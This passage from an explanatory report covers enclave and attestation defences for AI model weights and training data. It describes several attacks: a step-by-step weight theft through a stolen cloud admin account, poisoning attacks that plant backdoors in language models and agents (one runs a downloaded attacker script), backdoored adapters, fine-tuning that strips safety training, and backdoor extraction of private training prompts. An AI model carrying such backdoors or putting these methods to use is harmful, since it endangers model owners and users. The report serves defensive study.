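The CUDA path matters most for a model owner because it carries the weights and the users' data. Gu and colleagues could see that NVIDIA's closed software requests encryption keys and calls encryption functions, but they could only speculate about how it protects each kind of data. Asad and Grunseid partly checked this on Blackwell. They copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CPU and logged calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB, so encryption seems to have covered the whole copy. Their study measured speed and assumed the mode was secure, and their company, Confidential.ai, works in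 this field.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and hiding the timing differences. The only change they document in later drivers is that NVIDIA introduced two separate keys for memory wiping, where the driver had previously reused a key from another channel. One of the new keys wasn't yet in use, and they don't link the change to their report. The readable headers and unprotected signals remained.

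### What attestation proves

A valid report shows that a genuine chip of a certain type, in a certain mode, loaded software with certain hashes. It doesn't show that the data given to that software is trustworthy or that the software is free of bugs. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its enclave design doesn't cover. If the serving program has a bug in the code that reads requests, an attacker may be able to run commands inside the enclave, and a report on the originally loaded software would look the same.

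An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that a report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a machine in an attacker's home, where the attacker has all the time needed for physical attacks. They propose adding evidence from a security chip that the cloud provider vouches for, so that a customer can refuse machines outside the provider's data centres. The customer must then trust the provider again, but only to confirm the machine's location.

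Software can also change its behaviour after the measurement. The security company Trail of Bits found this when it reviewed Private Processing, Meta's enclave service for AI features in WhatsApp (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The service loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement, so someone who controlled the host could have put harmful settings in these files without changing the report. The hypervisor could also pass tables describing the virtual machine's hardware to the virtual machine, and a malicious hypervisor could have inserted extra ones.

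Trail of Bits' review *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems, eight of high severity. One was that the attestation didn't guarantee freshness. heise online's *Writing Help*, an article on this review and a second one by NCC Group, adds that the service at first had no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs. The service also didn't tie attestation to Meta's own CPUs, so an attacker might have impersonated it with a compromised AMD chip from elsewhere.

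CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) says Meta addressed every problem before launch, while heise online reports that Meta fixed most of the critical ones. Many of the problems were in how Meta used the hardware, and a customer who saw only a valid signature would have missed them.

### A stolen administrator account

An attacker may be able to get the weights without going near the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer who keeps the encrypted weights in AWS storage and the master key in AWS's key service. The key's policy allows decryption only if the request includes an attestation document with the hash of the approved image. The AWS hardware works perfectly, but a thief steals the password of an administrator of the developer's AWS account. The theft could then go like this:

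1. She searches the account's storage, finds the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, and copies both to her own computer.
2. She looks up which master key wrapped the data key.
3. She adds a rule to the master key's policy that lets her own login decrypt, without requiring attestation.
4. She asks the key service to unwrap the data key. Her request has no attestation document, so the service returns the data key in readable form.
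5. She decrypts the 140 GB of weights on her own computer, and deletes the new rule to make the change harder to notice.

The enclave keeps serving users during the theft, and every report it produces is valid. Isolation and attestation don't stop the thief, because she doesn't read protected memory or alter the approved software. Anyone who can edit the policy can effectively decrypt the weights, however few people the policy currently names.

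She may not need to edit the key's own policy. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from an enclave software vendor, warns that if a key also accepts the account's general access policies, any administrator of those policies can write one that bypasses the attestation condition. AWS also has grants, which add permissions to a key without changing either kind of policy. A developer who watches only the key policy for changes would miss both routes.

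Automated checks help catch honest mistakes. The cloud security tool Prowler has a check, *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, that flags any rule in an enclave key's policy that allows decryption without attestation. But a scan only finds rules that exist when it runs, so it can miss the thief's rule, which she needs for a few minutes at most.

Limiting who can change permissions on the key is a better defence, because it stops the thief before she gets the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. An alarm on any decryption without attestation would probably catch her, though perhaps not before she has the data key. Changing the master key afterwards wouldn't make her copy of the weights unreadable. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. Since a server needs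 the data key only when it starts, this should cause little trouble for a model that runs for weeks.

### Where to put the key service

The danger from a stolen cloud account depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Place | Who could still get the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account | Few, since it may already support attestation |
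| A machine the developer controls | Anyone who controls that machine | The developer must build a secure service, check reports correctly and protect the connection to it |
| Inside the enclave | Anyone who breaks the enclave or gets harmful software approved | The key may be lost when the enclave stops |

A developer who wants to keep the weights from the cloud provider gains little by giving the provider the key. Using the provider's service makes more sense when the developer trusts the provider and worries about outsiders breaking into a server.

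Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that moving the key service to the developer's own machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing its policy. The move does prevent edits through the cloud account, but an employee who runs the key server could still change the policy, so the move protects against the cloud company better than against the developer's own staff.

Putting the key service in the enclave deals with both, because the master key is never readable outside it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this arrangement. It is hard to build today because some enclaves cannot store secrets permanently. The service then has to run continuously and keep the master key in encrypted memory. If it crashes without a backup in another enclave, nobody can decrypt the stored weights.

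### Old images, tampered builds and debug mode

A key policy can also be too permissive because nobody has updated it. Suppose the developer discovers a bug in version 1 of the serving software that lets a malformed request run commands inside the enclave. She releases version 2 and adds its hash to the policy, but doesn't remove the hash of version 1. A hostile operator who kept the old image can start it on genuine hardware. The attestation report is accurate and the policy still allows version 1, so the key service sends the key. The operator then uses the bug to copy the weights.

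Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The developer can prevent it by removing the old hash as soon as no server needs the old version. A slow, careful rollout of version 2 therefore keeps the attack possible for longer.

The same problem can arise below the serving software. Trail of Bits reported that, in WhatsApp's service, nobody compared the firmware version in AMD's attestation report with the version in the chip's certificate. Without that comparison, a machine with old, vulnerable firmware might pass for an updated one. An attacker who could forge reports would not need old firmware, but forging them requires breaking the hardware's protection.

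The build system turns source code into the image that the enclave loads. An intruder who tampers with it can add code that sends out the weights, and the developer then unknowingly approves the hash of the altered image. Auditing the source code won't reveal the added code, which is only in the image. Whoever runs the build could also alter the image. If the developer builds it, users can't be sure it doesn't record their prompts, and if the operator builds it, the developer can't be sure it doesn't copy the weights.

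Reproducible builds are the main way to detect tampering with the build system. A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical image. The developer publishes the source and the image, and other parties build the image on their own machines. If their hashes match the published one, an intruder could have avoided notice only by tampering with all of the build systems in the same way. Users can then compare that hash with the one in the attestation report, which links the code they have read to the software that is running.

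This only works if every step is reproducible, including compiling the program, bundling it with the files it needs and packaging the result for the enclave. Even a different timestamp in the image changes the hash. If a fully reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or relying on an image that an independent group has built and checked. Trail of Bits found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the image for WhatsApp's service, which made independent review harder.

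Reproducible builds don't detect malicious code that is already in the source, or in a compiler that all the parties download from the same place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk about a project that downloaded its enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They recommend checking the build tools and including as little outside software in the image as possible.

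A simpler mistake is to give the key for the real weights to an enclave in debug mode. Some enclaves can start in this mode so that developers can look inside a program to find faults, but it lets the operator look inside too. Debug mode also has ordinary uses. Asad and Grunseid, for example, had to enable the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands. Attestation can prevent the mistake because it lets the key service tell debug enclaves from normal ones. Anjuna advises never giving debug enclaves access to production secrets. The developer has to write that rule into the key policy and keep it there after testing ends.

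## What can be attacked during pre-training, and what can an enclave stop?

An enclave can keep the operator of the training machines from copying the model, reading private data or changing the run. It does not protect against harmful documents that the developer has collected from the public web, and publishing such documents is the attack open to the most people.

### Poisoning public data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. An attacker can plant one during pre-training by publishing documents that pair the trigger with the behaviour and waiting for a developer to collect them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents this takes. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan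 Turing Institute. For the main experiment, they trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

The researchers wanted each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They then gave the model new text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of its answers. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

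The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The larger models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. The difference is large for big models, as the table shows. The table uses the experiment's average poisoned document length of 1,680 tokens.

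| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 documents as a share of the data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to fill 0.1% of the data | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If the attack depends on the number of documents an attacker plants, rather than their percentage of the training data, collecting more data doesn't protect the model. It may even help attackers, since collecting from more websites gives them more places to publish. If the percentage mattered, an attacker would need over 20 times as many documents for the larger model, and a developer could make the attack impractical by collecting more data.

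Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, with similar results. Both behaviours are simple, and Anthropic describes them as "low-stakes". The researchers trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters and didn't check whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further pre-training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

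A follow-up a year later used a more dangerous behaviour and included fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pre-training data. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and executes it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, so the backdoor stays useful long after training.

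The researchers tried two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on the target company's computers without further action by the attacker. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the punctuation marks. The rate for a single attempt is lower. Without a trigger, the agent produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

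Standard tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The backdoor hardly showed right after pre-training, because the models hadn't learned the format in which agents receive requests. It appeared once they learned that format from clean examples, and later rounds of fine-tuning barely weakened it.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, worked much better than sample conversations showing an agent obeying it. For the file path, the success rate was 92.7% with the prose documents and 3.2% with the sample conversations. The prose documents are also harder for developers to spot when they filter their data.

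The two studies don't show that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts. They trained all their models on the same amount of data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, as the attack's success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest.

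An attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general probably does need a substantial share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when part of its training data is corrupted. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which change with the model's size and the length of training. At a fixed ε, more clean data means that the attacker needs more corrupted data too. A backdoor gets around this because its trigger almost never occurs in the clean text, so little in the clean data teaches the model otherwise.

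Planting documents on the web only helps an attacker if they end up in the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues object in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that Wikipedia isn't typical of training data and that earlier work ignored developers' filtering. They propose a method for estimating how much malicious text survives collection and filtering, and conclude that public discussion pages on other people's websites are a possible route into the training set.

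To stop an attacker who can publish many poisoned documents, a filter must remove nearly all of them. If the attacker publishes 10,000 that reach the filter, it must remove 99% to leave only 100, and an attack with 100 failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, whatever the agent learned in training.

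An enclave would not have prevented any of these backdoors, because the approved software trains the model on the poisoned documents exactly as it does on the rest.

### Theft of checkpoints and optimiser state

Pre-training a large model takes weeks or months, and the weights are exposed throughout. On an ordinary server, the operator can copy them from memory or from checkpoints on disk. A checkpoint from late in the run is probably almost as useful as the finished model. A thief who also takes the optimiser state can continue the training smoothly and so get a head start on the developer's next version.

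An enclave protects the weights, gradients and optimiser state in memory. Checkpoints leave the enclave, so the training software has to encrypt each one before writing it to disk. In a discussion of inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that there are limits to how much data one key can safely encrypt, and that model weights are large enough to exceed them. A model owner may encrypt the weights only once for inference, but a long training run produces many checkpoints. Saving a full 980 GB snapshot of a 70-billion-parameter model once a day for 47 days produces about 46 TB, so the developer would have to change keys during the run.

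Restarts are also more awkward in pre-training than in inference. A developer who keeps the key service offline for safety would have to bring it back online whenever the run crashes, because the new enclave needs the key to load the last checkpoint. Traffic between servers needs protection too, because gradients and other intermediate results cross the network throughout the run.

The protection an enclave gives depends on whom it is set up to keep out. Usually it excludes the cloud company, but the developer's engineers can still log in to the virtual machine, look at the weights and use the keys to decrypt checkpoints. This suits a developer that rents its servers and trusts its staff. It doesn't stop an engineer, or an outsider who has stolen an engineer's password, from copying a checkpoint.

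The stricter design also keeps out the developer's own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to approach it for models with dangerous capabilities. The easier one is to train on well-guarded ordinary servers, encrypt the finished model for its serving enclave and immediately destroy the readable copies. The weights are readable for the whole run, so an insider has weeks to take them. The other is to train entirely inside an enclave and encrypt the finished model there, so that no readable copy exists outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the details of this second method to others.

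A training setup in which nobody can read the weights would be hard to work with. Researchers regularly examine a model during training to find out why its loss has jumped or whether it is learning what they want. Every tool they use for this would have to run inside an enclave, and someone would have to check that its output can't be used to smuggle the weights out. If the only key that decrypts the checkpoints is held in enclaves and they all fail, the developer loses every checkpoint and has to start the run again.

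Even this design fails if one engineer alone can approve new training software, because a few lines of code hidden in an update could write the weights out unencrypted.

### Tampering with the run

An operator who controls an ordinary training server can add poisoned documents directly to the training files, without having to publish them on the web. No filter will check the documents again at that stage. The operator can also change the training code or edit the weights in a saved checkpoint. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) add in *PAL*M* that changing only the order of the training data can affect properties of the model such as its fairness.

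An enclave stops some of these changes by itself. For others, the training software needs to do extra checks.

| Change | Effect of the enclave |
|---|---|
| The operator edits weights or code in memory | The hardware blocks or detects the change |
| The operator starts an altered training program | The measurement is wrong, so the key service withholds the keys |
| The operator edits a saved checkpoint | The software can detect this if it authenticates checkpoints when loading them |
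| The operator changes or reorders training files on disk | The launch report stays the same, so the software has to check the data as it reads it |
| Someone changes a settings file that the program reads after launch | The launch report stays the same unless the software also measures its settings |
| The developer approves software containing a malicious package | The measurement matches, because the developer approved that exact software |
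| The approved data contains a poisoned web page | The measurement matches, and training proceeds normally |

Checking the files once at the start isn't enough if they stay on a disk that the operator controls, because the operator could swap them after the check. Similarly, after a crash, the operator could supply an old checkpoint in place of the latest one. The old checkpoint would decrypt correctly because it is genuine, so the software needs a protected record of which checkpoint is the newest.

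Compromised packages are a bigger problem for training than for inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed serving program to work for many models with few changes, but engineers adjust training software often, sometimes in the middle of a run. Each new version has a new measurement to approve and could introduce a compromised package.

A malicious package inside a training enclave can read and change the weights. Strict limits on the enclave's network connections could make it harder for the package to send the weights out. They wouldn't stop it from planting a backdoor in the model, because planting one needs no connection. The developer would then export the backdoor with the finished weights.

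A CPU enclave can give some protection against tampering without a confidential GPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system for differentially private training, which limits what a model can learn from any one record and adds random noise to hide the rest. The enclave holds the model, the optimiser state and the source of randomness. An ordinary GPU does most of the calculation, and the enclave checks it by repeating a random sample of the work.

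Suppose the enclave repeats a random 1% of the batches and notices every error in them. An operator who tampers with a single batch has a 99% chance of escaping detection. If he slips one poisoned document into each of 250 batches, that chance falls to 0.99^250, or about 8%. Random checks therefore work best against attacks that need many small changes, as the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiment did. These checks protect only the correctness of the calculation. The operator could still copy the data and weights, because they must be readable for the GPU to process them.

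### Private training data

Much pre-training data is public, but developers may add licensed books, medical records, source code or conversations with users. Even a collection of public text can be a trade secret, because rivals would like to know which sources a developer chose and in what proportions. On an ordinary server, the operator can read all of this data.

Enclaves are well suited to this threat because key release works for training data as it does for weights. However, the data has to stay encrypted everywhere outside the enclave. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the host and can read its disks and any memory the enclave doesn't cover. Large datasets often don't fit in memory, so training software commonly leaves them on disk and loads records as needed. Temporary files and logs can also leak data if the software writes them unencrypted.

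The operator can also see how large the dataset is and when the software reads each part of the disk. From this, he could probably work out how many times the developer trained on the full dataset, and perhaps which parts the model saw most often. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from their threat model, so their system's guarantees don't cover either.

The finished model may also reveal private data, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them to users. An enclave does not affect what the model memorises. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, is meant to limit such leaks, and an enclave can help by proving that the software added the noise.

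### Attested records of training

A customer or regulator may want to know which data and code produced a model. A normal attestation report covers only the software at launch, while an attested training record also covers the data and code that the machine loads later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines one approach, which the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on at the time. Keys built into the CPU and GPU sign a record of the starting software and of a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all data and code loaded after launch. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

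Chantasantitam and colleagues built a working system of this kind with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. To produce a record of a training run, it works as follows:

1. Someone requests the record and supplies a fresh challenge.
2. The confidential virtual machine hashes the training settings, the model's architecture and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It also obtains an attestation report from the GPU.
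3. It trains the model, hashing the data along the way if the dataset is too large to load at once.
4. It hashes the finished weights.
5. The CPU signs a report containing all the hashes, the challenge and the measurement of the training software.

A customer can then check the signature and compare the hashes with known values. The hashes don't reveal the data or the weights, so the developer can keep both secret.

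Hashing a dataset on disk was the hardest part. Training software usually picks records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. The system uses a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on order. It turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

MSH = h(b₁) × h(b₂) × h(b₃) × …

Here h(b) is the number for record b, and the system multiplies these numbers in a finite field, which keeps the result at a fixed size. If the software reads a record twice, that record's number appears twice in the product.

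By itself, this hash would also miss an operator who swaps records, because the product would stay the same. The system therefore hashes each record together with the position the software requested. If the software requests records 1 and 2 and receives A and B, the product is h(A,1) × h(B,2), whichever it reads first. If the operator swaps them, the product becomes h(B,1) × h(A,2), which no longer matches, so the customer can see that something went wrong.

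The added time depends heavily on where the data is stored. In one test, the system calculated statistics about BookCorpus, a collection of books, and proved that they were correct. The proof added about four seconds to a job of more than five and a half hours when the dataset was in protected memory, but raised the time from 332 to 577 minutes, an increase of 74%, when it was on disk. The researchers report this increase as 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the new total. They also give an overhead of less than 11% for "common operations", which clearly doesn't include this case. Pre-training involves much more calculation per record, so hashing should take a smaller share of the time.

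The system is far from ready for the largest models. The researchers tested the training record on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using one GPU. The largest models have more than a thousand times as many parameters and train on many servers. *Atlas* (2025), another design for recording how developers build models, lists coordinating enclaves across several training machines as future work.

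A training record proves where a model came from, but not that the model is good or safe. If a developer trains on a dataset with 250 poisoned documents, the record will correctly show the hash of that dataset. The same system can prove that the developer ran a particular filter on the data, but not that the filter found all the poison. Records are more useful once someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, because customers can then check which models used it, if the developers kept records and someone still has a copy of the data to compare with the hash.

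It isn't clear whether any developer has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) inside enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present it as an option for dangerous models but don't describe anyone doing it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* calls training entirely in an enclave often impractical, but it refers to CPU enclaves, and confidential GPUs have removed part of that obstacle. To measure speed, Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters in confidential mode on a single server with eight GPUs. They didn't test training across several servers, which a frontier model would require. A developer might also have good reasons not to publish how it protects its training cluster.

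## What can be attacked during fine-tuning, and what can an enclave stop?

Fine-tuning often involves parties that don't fully trust each other. A customer has private data, a developer owns the base model, and a cloud company owns the machines. An enclave can stop them from reading each other's files during the run. It can't detect harmful data or a harmful base model, and if it hides the data from the developer, the developer can no longer check for harmful examples.

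Fine-tuning datasets are small, often a few thousand examples, so a few dozen bad ones can change the model. The runs are short too. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 2,048 examples in 63 seconds. An intruder has little time to interfere with such a run, but anyone who pays for a fine-tuning service can upload bad data without breaking in.

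### A hospital and a closed model

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patient notes with matching summaries and wants a model that can summarize new notes. Hospitals often fine-tune smaller models on their own machines to keep control of their records, according to *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on poisoned fine-tuning data. This hospital prefers a stronger model, but the company that owns it won't hand over the weights. Instead, the company trains an adapter on the hospital's notes, using GPUs rented from a cloud provider.

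| Party | What it can see without an enclave | What it can see with a strict enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own notes and the tuned model's answers | The same, plus a report on the training software |
| Company | Notes, base weights, adapter and later prompts | Base weights, size of the dataset, and whatever the approved software reports |
| Cloud provider | Notes, base weights, adapter and later prompts, by reading memory | Encrypted files, plus their sizes and the timing of the run |

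In the strict setup, the hospital and the company each encrypt their files. They release the keys only to an enclave running a training program that both have approved, and neither can log in to the enclave. If the company's engineers can log in, the enclave hides the hospital's notes from the cloud provider but not from the company.

*Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) describes key release for a simpler case, such as a bank or hospital that adapts a public model, owns the result and distrusts only the cloud. It assumes that users trust whoever provides the model. A hospital that doesn't trust the company providing the model has to check the enclave itself, which it can do only if the company allows it.

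The adapter also needs protection after the run because it may contain traces of the notes. If the company gets a readable copy, it can combine the adapter with its base model and query the result as often as it likes. Encrypting the adapter so that only a serving enclave can decrypt it prevents this, but the model's answers to the hospital's users could still include something from the notes.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data is more likely to leak than pre-training data because fine-tuning datasets are small and often repetitive. They cite work that recovered personal information from fine-tuned models. By contrast, a large study of pre-training data found that attempts to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text did barely better than guessing.

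### Malicious base models and adapters

Many developers start from a model or adapter downloaded from a public platform. Some file formats let a model file contain code that runs when someone loads it. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets.

Inside an enclave, this code would run alongside the decrypted patient notes, just as a malicious package would. Even if the software hashes the file and adds the hash to its report, a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer chose.

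A file without any malicious code can still contain a backdoor in its weights. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested how easily someone could publish an adapter with such a backdoor. The adapter turned a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a security filter that labelled prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. Lelle started with 546 training examples and added copies of hijacking attempts that contained a trigger phrase and were labelled "harmless".

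With 10 of these copies, the trigger almost never worked. It got 31% of hijacking attempts past the filter with 15 copies, 73% with 20, and all of them with 25 copies, which made up about 4% of the training data. The filter was 95.7% accurate on ordinary prompts with or without the 25 poisoned examples, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the backdoor. A 7-billion-parameter model was easier to backdoor. Its trigger worked 58% of the time with five poisoned examples and nearly every time with 15.

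One of the two ways Lelle tried to find backdoored adapters was to run each adapter with many different phrases and look for any that changed its answers unusually often. It perfectly separated 34 clean and poisoned adapters when some of the test phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

A defender can't easily guess which phrases to test. The main trigger was a citation of a particular internet standard. The backdoor also responded to citations of other standards in the same series, but mostly ignored citations with the same structure from other organisations. With a different trigger made of common words, one of the test's two statistics failed completely.

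The other method looks for statistical signs of poisoning in the adapter's weights, so the defender doesn't need to guess the trigger. It was perfect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but much closer to chance on the 7-billion-parameter one, where random differences between training runs hid those signs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy with different statistics on three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It covers only the attention layers, while Lelle found the strongest signs elsewhere in the network. Neither result shows that scanning weights works on large models.

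The hospital couldn't scan the base model, because it never gets the weights. It could only test the model's behaviour or ask the company to let an independent party scan the weights.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The hospital's own dataset may also be poisoned, either by a contractor who prepares the summaries or through a public medical dataset that the hospital uses to supplement its notes. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, an attack on a clinical model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. The backdoor succeeded 90% of the time when the trigger was present, and the model stayed accurate on normal records. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make an urgent case look safe and delay treatment.

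Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pre-training, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Adding more clean data made little difference to how well a backdoor worked, including in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) asked a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, which contained no German, it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the new model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

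They repeated the experiment with a fixed total of 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. German responses peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. Training longer on only poisoned lists didn't produce the effect.

The researchers explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, the model learns how strongly German goes with the task (writing lists) and with the trigger (the name Michael):

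German = a × task + b × trigger

Here, task and trigger are 1 when present and 0 when absent. Every poisoned example contains both, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data. Training tends to put most of the weight on a, so the name has little effect in an ordinary question about another subject, where the task is absent. The clean lists contain the task but have no link to German, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1, until the name alone is enough to trigger German.

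The effect can also occur without hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with a 19th-century bird name. After they added 20,000 requests from other users with modern names, the share of answers to Michael that were in a 19th-century style rose from 8.1% to 71.9%.

A more worrying experiment used examples of a model cheating on tasks, with an instruction to focus only on passing the grading test. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. These experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the effect disappeared when there were too few poisoned examples.

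This is a problem for anyone who checks data in separate batches. The hospital might fine-tune a test model on the contractor's 1,000 notes, find nothing wrong, and then activate a backdoor by adding 4,000 of its own. Testing a model trained on the final mixture would be safer, although the test could still miss an unknown trigger. *SCOUT* instead tries to filter out poisoned examples before training.

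As in pre-training, an enclave can help stop the cloud provider from adding poison to an approved dataset, but it does nothing about poison that was already there.

### Loss of safety training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo this, and some customers do it on purpose. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Other researchers got harmful training data past a provider's checks by disguising it. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and these results don't show how well today's services would resist. But Zhou and colleagues list defences against disguised training data as an open problem.

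A customer can also weaken the safeguards by accident. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests the safety of medical advice in three-turn Japanese conversations. It compares two medical models with the general models that other developers fine-tuned to make them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Since each pair shares a base model, fine-tuning is the likely cause.

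Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested several pairs of models and found that safety consistently improved in the UltraMedical family but got worse in three others (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe). In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. The hospital can't know how training on its notes affects safety until it tests the tuned model.

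*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from below 10% to as much as 87.12%. The researchers specially selected these recordings, so an ordinary dataset would probably do less damage.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why harmless data has this effect. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, so a small change in how the model begins can prevent a refusal. It may also depend on a small part of the weights, which fine-tuning can easily overwrite. Another explanation is that the model drifts back towards what it learned in pre-training, because pre-training uses far more data than safety training.

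An enclave has no effect on any of these causes, because the approved program itself changes the weights.

### Recovering the data from the finished model

A malicious base model can make leaks of fine-tuning data much worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, studied a developer who hides a backdoor in a model before publishing it. Another company then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it to users. The developer can only send requests to the tuned model, like any other user, but can use the backdoor to make it repeat the private training prompts.

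The researchers tested this on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two datasets of 5,000 examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the training prompts word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker already knew how the prompts began. The backdoor didn't noticeably reduce the models' scores on general tests.

The leak depends on a default setting in several fine-tuning programs, which trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers and so encourages it to memorise the prompts. Training only on the answers should weaken the attack, but might not stop the answers from leaking. Zhang and colleagues also tried testing models for unusual recall, training for longer and adding noise through differential privacy. None of these worked well without making the model much less useful.

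In the hospital's case, the prompts are the patient notes. The enclave would stop the company from reading them during fine-tuning, but if the company had planted a backdoor, it could later get them by questioning the tuned model. The hospital should therefore require the serving software to answer only its own staff. The enclave helps enforce this, because the company can't change that software unnoticed or run the adapter anywhere else. If the hospital opens the model to the public, the company can question it like anyone else, and an attacker may also recover some data without a backdoor.

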